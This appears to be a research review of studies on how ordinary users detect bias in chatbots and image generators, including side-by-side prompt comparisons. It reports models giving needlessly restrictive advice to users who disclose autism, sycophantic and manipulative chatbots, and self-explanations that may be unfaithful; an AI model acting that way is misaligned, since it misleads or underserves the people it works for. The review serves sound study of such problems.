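Readers disagree partly because their experiences differ. *Investigating What Factors Influence Users' Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination* (Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) asked 2,179 people to rate the harm in image-search results that earlier research had identified as biased. People from marginalized genders or sexual orientations gave higher ratings, as did those who experienced discrimination more often. Familiarity with algorithmic systems had no significant effect, which is another reason to doubt that technical training alone would help readers recognize bias.

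Belonging to a marginalized race had no significant effect either. But in the experiments with facial expressions, Black participants were more likely than white participants to see bias, often when the unhappy faces were Black. People may be most alert to bias against their own group, but Kingsley and colleagues asked everyone about biases against several groups.

Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, studied a change much closer to word substitution. They asked six language models for advice about everyday dilemmas, with or without a statement such as "I am autistic". The statement made the models more cautious. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, advised declining social invitations 74.4% of the time when the user disclosed autism and 15.5% of the time otherwise.

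The researchers then interviewed 11 autistic adults, who saw bar charts of such differences and pairs of full answers side by side. When a model advised a user who had disclosed autism against asking someone out, one participant was furious and another said it "kind of makes sense". Some valued cautious advice as protection against burnout, while others found it restrictive. Wohn and colleagues argue that what one user sees as bias, another can see as personalization. People who disclose autism usually want the advice to change, so they have to judge whether the change suits them.

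How participants saw the difference also affected their opinions. Many assumed from the bar charts that the model's reasoning was biased or condescending, then judged it less harshly after reading the model's own explanation of a decision. One said she had "jumped to a conclusion that was more negative than the reality". But a model's explanation of itself can sound considerate without being faithful, and she had no way to check it. Participants also often judged the full answers more favorably than the charts, because they could see the reasoning. The two formats showed different examples, and 11 interviews can't establish a general effect. Still, a word-substitution explanation of a chatbot's advice would normally show the full answers, and the reasons given in them may make a biased difference look sensible.

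## Studies of ordinary users looking for problems in AI systems

Participants in the crowd study judged differences that researchers had already found, tested and described. People who use a chatbot or an image generator have to notice a problem before they can judge it, usually in an output they requested for some other purpose. Researchers use the term "user audit" when ordinary users search an AI system for harmful or biased behavior. Word substitution could help with such a search if people notice more when they see two outputs side by side. Testing this would require giving a comparison tool to only some of the people searching the same system, which none of the studies below did.

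### Audits that begin in everyday use

In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) studied how people detect, understand and question harmful machine behavior while using a system day to day. In one of their cases, a researcher posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and the site's software cropped it to show only him. Other users joined him in testing the software, building on one another's findings and posting evidence for and against a racial pattern. Twitter had said it tested the cropping software for bias before using it.

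Users can catch such problems partly because they know things that developers do not. Shen and colleagues describe a team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning program. The team learned only after release that the program labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

These cases became known because the users succeeded, so they don't show how often people overlook a problem or raise a false alarm. "Everyday" describes how people came across the problem rather than who they were. Several of the audits that Shen and colleagues list, including the one on Twitter, began with a researcher or a programmer.

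### Comparing two prompts with WeAudit

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a tool for finding harmful output from text-to-image models. Users can view the images for one prompt or compare the images for two prompts side by side. The tool also keeps a history of their prompts, offers examples of known problems and shows which topics other people have reported.

Before building it, the researchers watched 11 people aged 18 to 80 search for problems. Ten of the 11 had never used an image generator. All of them found it helpful to have two browser windows side by side, but they did not always know what was wrong with a difference they saw. One person compared "Rich People" with "Poor People" and noticed that the poor people all dressed alike, but was unsure how to explain why this was a problem.

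The main study involved 45 students at an American university who were studying subjects including computer science, design and public policy. After a ten-minute introduction to bias in image generators, they spent 40 minutes examining one, Stable Diffusion. They submitted 164 reports, and 74% of these compared the outputs of different prompts. On average, the students spent 82.6% of their time on the comparison page.

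One student at first saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people", but their quality was clearly worse than that of the images for "Indian people", which the student called "unfair for people like me who come from Pakistan". The two prompts were a minimal pair. A user who tried only one of them could easily have missed the problem, because it shows only when the two groups' images are compared. Several students also noticed harms when they looked back through their earlier prompts, so an ordinary history page may provide some of the same benefit.

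All 45 students had the comparison page, so the study can't show how many of these problems they would have found without it. The 74% figure measures only how often they used comparisons. The tool also encouraged them to compare, because some of its examples were pairs, such as "A politician giving a speech" and "A politician's secretary giving a speech". One student viewed an example about professional and unprofessional hairstyles and immediately reported on professional and unprofessional headshots.

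Students who viewed more examples submitted more reports for each prompt they tried (*r* = 0.769). The examples may have taught students what to look for or just given them something to copy. Deng and colleagues observed that students who viewed many examples often submitted direct variations on them.

Another 84 people, recruited online, checked the reports. On average, about 80% of those who checked a report could understand why its author found the images harmful. This is a fairly weak test, since a reader can understand a complaint about a difference that would disappear with a new set of images. The students tried about five sets of prompts for every report they submitted, and each prompt produced only a handful of images, so some of the differences they reported may have been due to chance.

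The students also looked mostly for problems they expected to find. Race and gender accounted for 69% of the labels they used for affected groups. A comparison tool can show what changes when "Indian" replaces "Pakistani", but only if the user thinks to try that substitution.

Images are also easier to compare than text. A person can take in a dozen pictures at a glance, while two long chatbot answers take minutes to read and may differ in every sentence. Deng and colleagues expect people auditing text to need more help, such as highlighted passages.

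### Searching a chatbot's answers

In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024), Łajewska, Balog and colleagues tested whether people notice flaws when they see only one answer to each question. They wrote several versions of answers to everyday questions and had Mechanical Turk workers rate them. In one task, 96 people rated answers that were either accurate or contained false statements. One false answer recommended the Penedès region of Spain to a traveler who liked hiking and Malbec wine, although Penedès does not produce Malbec. People's ratings of accuracy hardly depended on whether the answer was true.

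In a separate task, 27 people rated answers that were either balanced or one-sided. They noticed one-sidedness, for example when an answer about the Watergate scandal left out the partial recovery of President Nixon's reputation. The effects were small to medium, and participants were asked directly about balance, which may have led them to consider it.

Łajewska and colleagues showed each worker only one version of an answer because they thought the differences would be too obvious if the versions appeared together. Word-substitution explanations also depend on the assumption that differences are obvious side by side, but the study did not test it.

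Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, asked 254 people in the United States to question a chatbot freely and investigate whether it gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. The researchers provided a tool for talking to the chatbot and flagging issues. Participants held 551 conversations, about two each, mostly on topics related to their everyday use of chatbots. They often failed to find the problems they had expected.

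Some of those problems may not have existed, but Tolsdorf and colleagues conclude that lay users have sensible concerns and lack the means to investigate them. According to a University of Maryland article about the study, *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, participants had no effective way to test the chatbot systematically. They often looked for obvious faults, such as political favoritism or help with illegal acts. A single answer can reveal whether a chatbot will help with a crime, but it usually can't reveal whether the chatbot treats two groups differently.

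Word substitution would give people at least one systematic strategy, which is to change who the request is about and ask again. The study did not test whether this would have helped.

### Greater trust after looking for faults

Participants in the same study considered the chatbot more trustworthy after probing it, whether or not they had found a problem. These included some who had been skeptical at first. Participants who began with more trust were less likely to flag anything.

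According to the University of Maryland, many participants treated the session as a personal audit and assumed the chatbot was reliable if it passed. Two conversations are a very weak test. If a chatbot gave a biased answer in one of every 20 conversations, about 90% of users who had two conversations would see no bias.

Some increase in trust can still be reasonable, because a person who expected serious faults and found only a minor one has reason to trust the chatbot more. The increase may also have little to do with the search for problems, since Tolsdorf and colleagues found that people relied heavily on how well the chatbot performed and how useful it seemed. People who spent the same time using it for ordinary tasks might have come to trust it just as much.

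The result suggests a risk in giving lay users a word-substitution tool. If they try two or three swaps and the answers stay much the same, they may decide that the chatbot is fair, although they have tested very little of its behavior.

### What motivated users can find

People who look for bias in AI models can find it without technical methods. Penn State's *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods* describes a competition called the Bias-a-Thon, in which 52 people submitted 75 prompts that had drawn biased answers from eight AI models. Participants wrote their prompts in everyday language and explained what they thought was wrong with each answer. Some described imaginary situations or asked about subjects they knew well.

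The researchers then ran the 75 prompts on several models, and 53 prompts produced similar responses. The other 22 may have exposed a bias in one model or a chance bad answer. The reproducible cases covered eight kinds of bias, including age, disability and language. In the winning entry, models rated people with clear skin as more trustworthy than people with acne, and people with high cheekbones as more employable than people with low ones. The organizers thought earlier research had overlooked this bias.

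The competition shows that ordinary wording can expose a bias, but not how likely a typical user is to find one, because entrants chose to take part and had no reason to submit prompts that revealed nothing. Tolsdorf and colleagues counted everyone they recruited, including those who found nothing. This difference alone could explain why lay users look capable in the competition and poorly equipped in the study.

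### Differences that one user cannot see

Researchers can replace a word in many prompts and count the results, which lets them look for differences too small to notice in conversation. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) sent 30 requests for career advice to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Each request began with a description of the user, such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". They varied the age, gender and national origin in this description, which gave eight versions of each request.

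Neither model refused any request. The researchers then counted hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps", and reported the average number per 100 words:

| User described in the prompt | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Older woman, US-born | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Older woman, immigrant | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Older man, US-born | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Older man, immigrant | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Younger woman, US-born | 0.63 | 0.30 |
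| Younger woman, immigrant | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Younger man, US-born | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Younger man, immigrant | 0.77 | 0.23 |

GPT-4 hedged more with younger US-born men than with older US-born women (*p* = 0.012). The answers were about 150 words long, so the gap of 0.33 hedging words per 100 words amounts to one extra hedging word in every two answers. The gap may be only one word in every three answers, because every average in the table is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which suggests that the figures are counts per answer, averaged over 30 answers.

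A young man who reads "you might consider" in his advice cannot tell that an older woman would have received slightly firmer wording. Seeing her answer next to his often wouldn't reveal the difference, because the two would contain the same number of hedging words.

The audit is weak evidence that GPT-4 treats these users differently. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues generated only one answer for each version of a request and had no baseline for how much answers change when a request is merely paraphrased. They compared 28 pairs of identities on four measures for each of two models, which makes 224 comparisons. About 11 of these would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance even if identity had no effect. They did not correct for this, and they describe their results as exploratory.

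An earlier OpenAI study of ChatGPT used far more data. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) examined fairness toward the people who use a chatbot, rather than people about whom an institution makes decisions. According to OpenAI's summary, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), the researchers changed the user's name in otherwise identical requests, for instance from John to Amanda. They then used GPT-4o to rate whether differences between the responses reflected a harmful stereotype. Its ratings matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time for gender, but less often for race and ethnicity.

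The study drew on millions of real requests. GPT-4o identified harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% for some tasks on older models. OpenAI concluded that individual users were unlikely to notice the differences, but even rare patterns could do harm in aggregate.

At that rate, a user who compared the responses to a male and a female name would have about a 10% chance of finding a harmful stereotype in 100 requests, and would need nearly 700 requests for a 50% chance. In ordinary use, users see only the response to their own name, so they have nothing to compare it with.

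Users can also miss a difference in how often something happens. OpenAI found that ChatGPT wrote stories with female main characters more often for users with female-sounding names. A woman who receives such a story has no reason to find it unusual, since men receive them too. Suppose a chatbot chose a female main character in 60% of stories for women and 50% of stories for men. Someone would need nearly 400 stories for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance threshold.

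A word-substitution explanation shows users the answer someone else would have received, but not how common such differences are. Users could pool their results, as they did on Twitter, but they would also have to report the pairs that showed no difference. Otherwise, they could collect many alarming screenshots even from an unbiased model, because harmless rewording alone can change many answers, as Yang and colleagues found.

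Large audits by developers also have limits. OpenAI was assessing its own product, and its figures depend on which responses GPT-4o classified as harmful stereotypes. The study looked only at names, mostly in English, and covered two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, so it could not have found the preference for clear skin identified by the winning Bias-a-Thon entry.

Automated audits can raise false alarms too. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) describes a program that writes questions to expose bias. Simple versions produced some questions that caused the program's judge to wrongly detect bias. The researchers therefore compare answers to questions that differ only in an attribute such as sex.

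### ChatGPT's stories with one word replaced

No controlled experiment appears to have tested word-substitution explanations with lay users of a deployed assistant. The closest study, *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (Gaba, Wall and colleagues, 2025), reports 25 interviews. The researchers gave ChatGPT 3.5 four prompts, such as "Tell me a story about a person buying a car", and replaced "person" with "man", "woman" or "non-binary person". Participants read one version each of three stories and all four versions of the last, so they could compare those four directly.

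Nine participants were non-binary or transgender, eight were women and eight were men. Their average age was about 26, and all of them used ChatGPT at least once a week. Nine had little background in AI, and the others had a moderate or extensive background.

Participants noticed contrasts that a single story could not have shown. One observed that the women in the stories moved toward independence, while the men were assumed to have it from the start. Another said that the theme was independence in stories about women and identity in stories about non-binary people. Participants of all genders criticized stories that reduced non-binary people to their struggles, although two men saw nothing wrong with these stories. Participants in the crowd study were divided in similar ways.

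The interviews don't show that people would have noticed these patterns by themselves, because after each prompt the interviewer asked whether ChatGPT was making assumptions about gender and whether anyone could find the text offensive. Participants also saw too few stories to know which patterns were typical. The researchers had generated 40 stories about a "person", and ChatGPT made the character a woman in 22 of them and a man in 15. Someone who read only one of these stories could have concluded that ChatGPT assumes a person is female, or male, depending on the story.

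Participants trusted ChatGPT less after the interviews, whereas probing had increased trust in the study by Tolsdorf and colleagues. The prepared comparisons may have shown participants faults that people rarely find in free conversation. But the interviews also included more than an hour of questions, many of them about bias, and used an older model. Gaba and colleagues say they cannot tell whether trust fell because people had reflected on the stories or because they sensed what the interviewers expected. Trust fell most among participants who already knew a moderate amount about bias in language models. Those who knew very little or a great deal barely changed their ratings.

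Researchers have run controlled experiments on other aids for chatbot users. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that sides too readily with its users. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot, but not its effect on whether they said they felt in the right or intended to make amends. A word-substitution explanation could likewise persuade someone that a chatbot is biased without making them less likely to follow its advice.

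*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment in which people talk to a manipulative chatbot, with or without notices that point out its tactics. The researchers record how people respond and whether their beliefs shift. A similar experiment could randomly assign lay users to look for problems in an assistant with or without word-substitution explanations. If some users tested a version with a known bias and others a version without it, the researchers could count false alarms as well as the problems people found.
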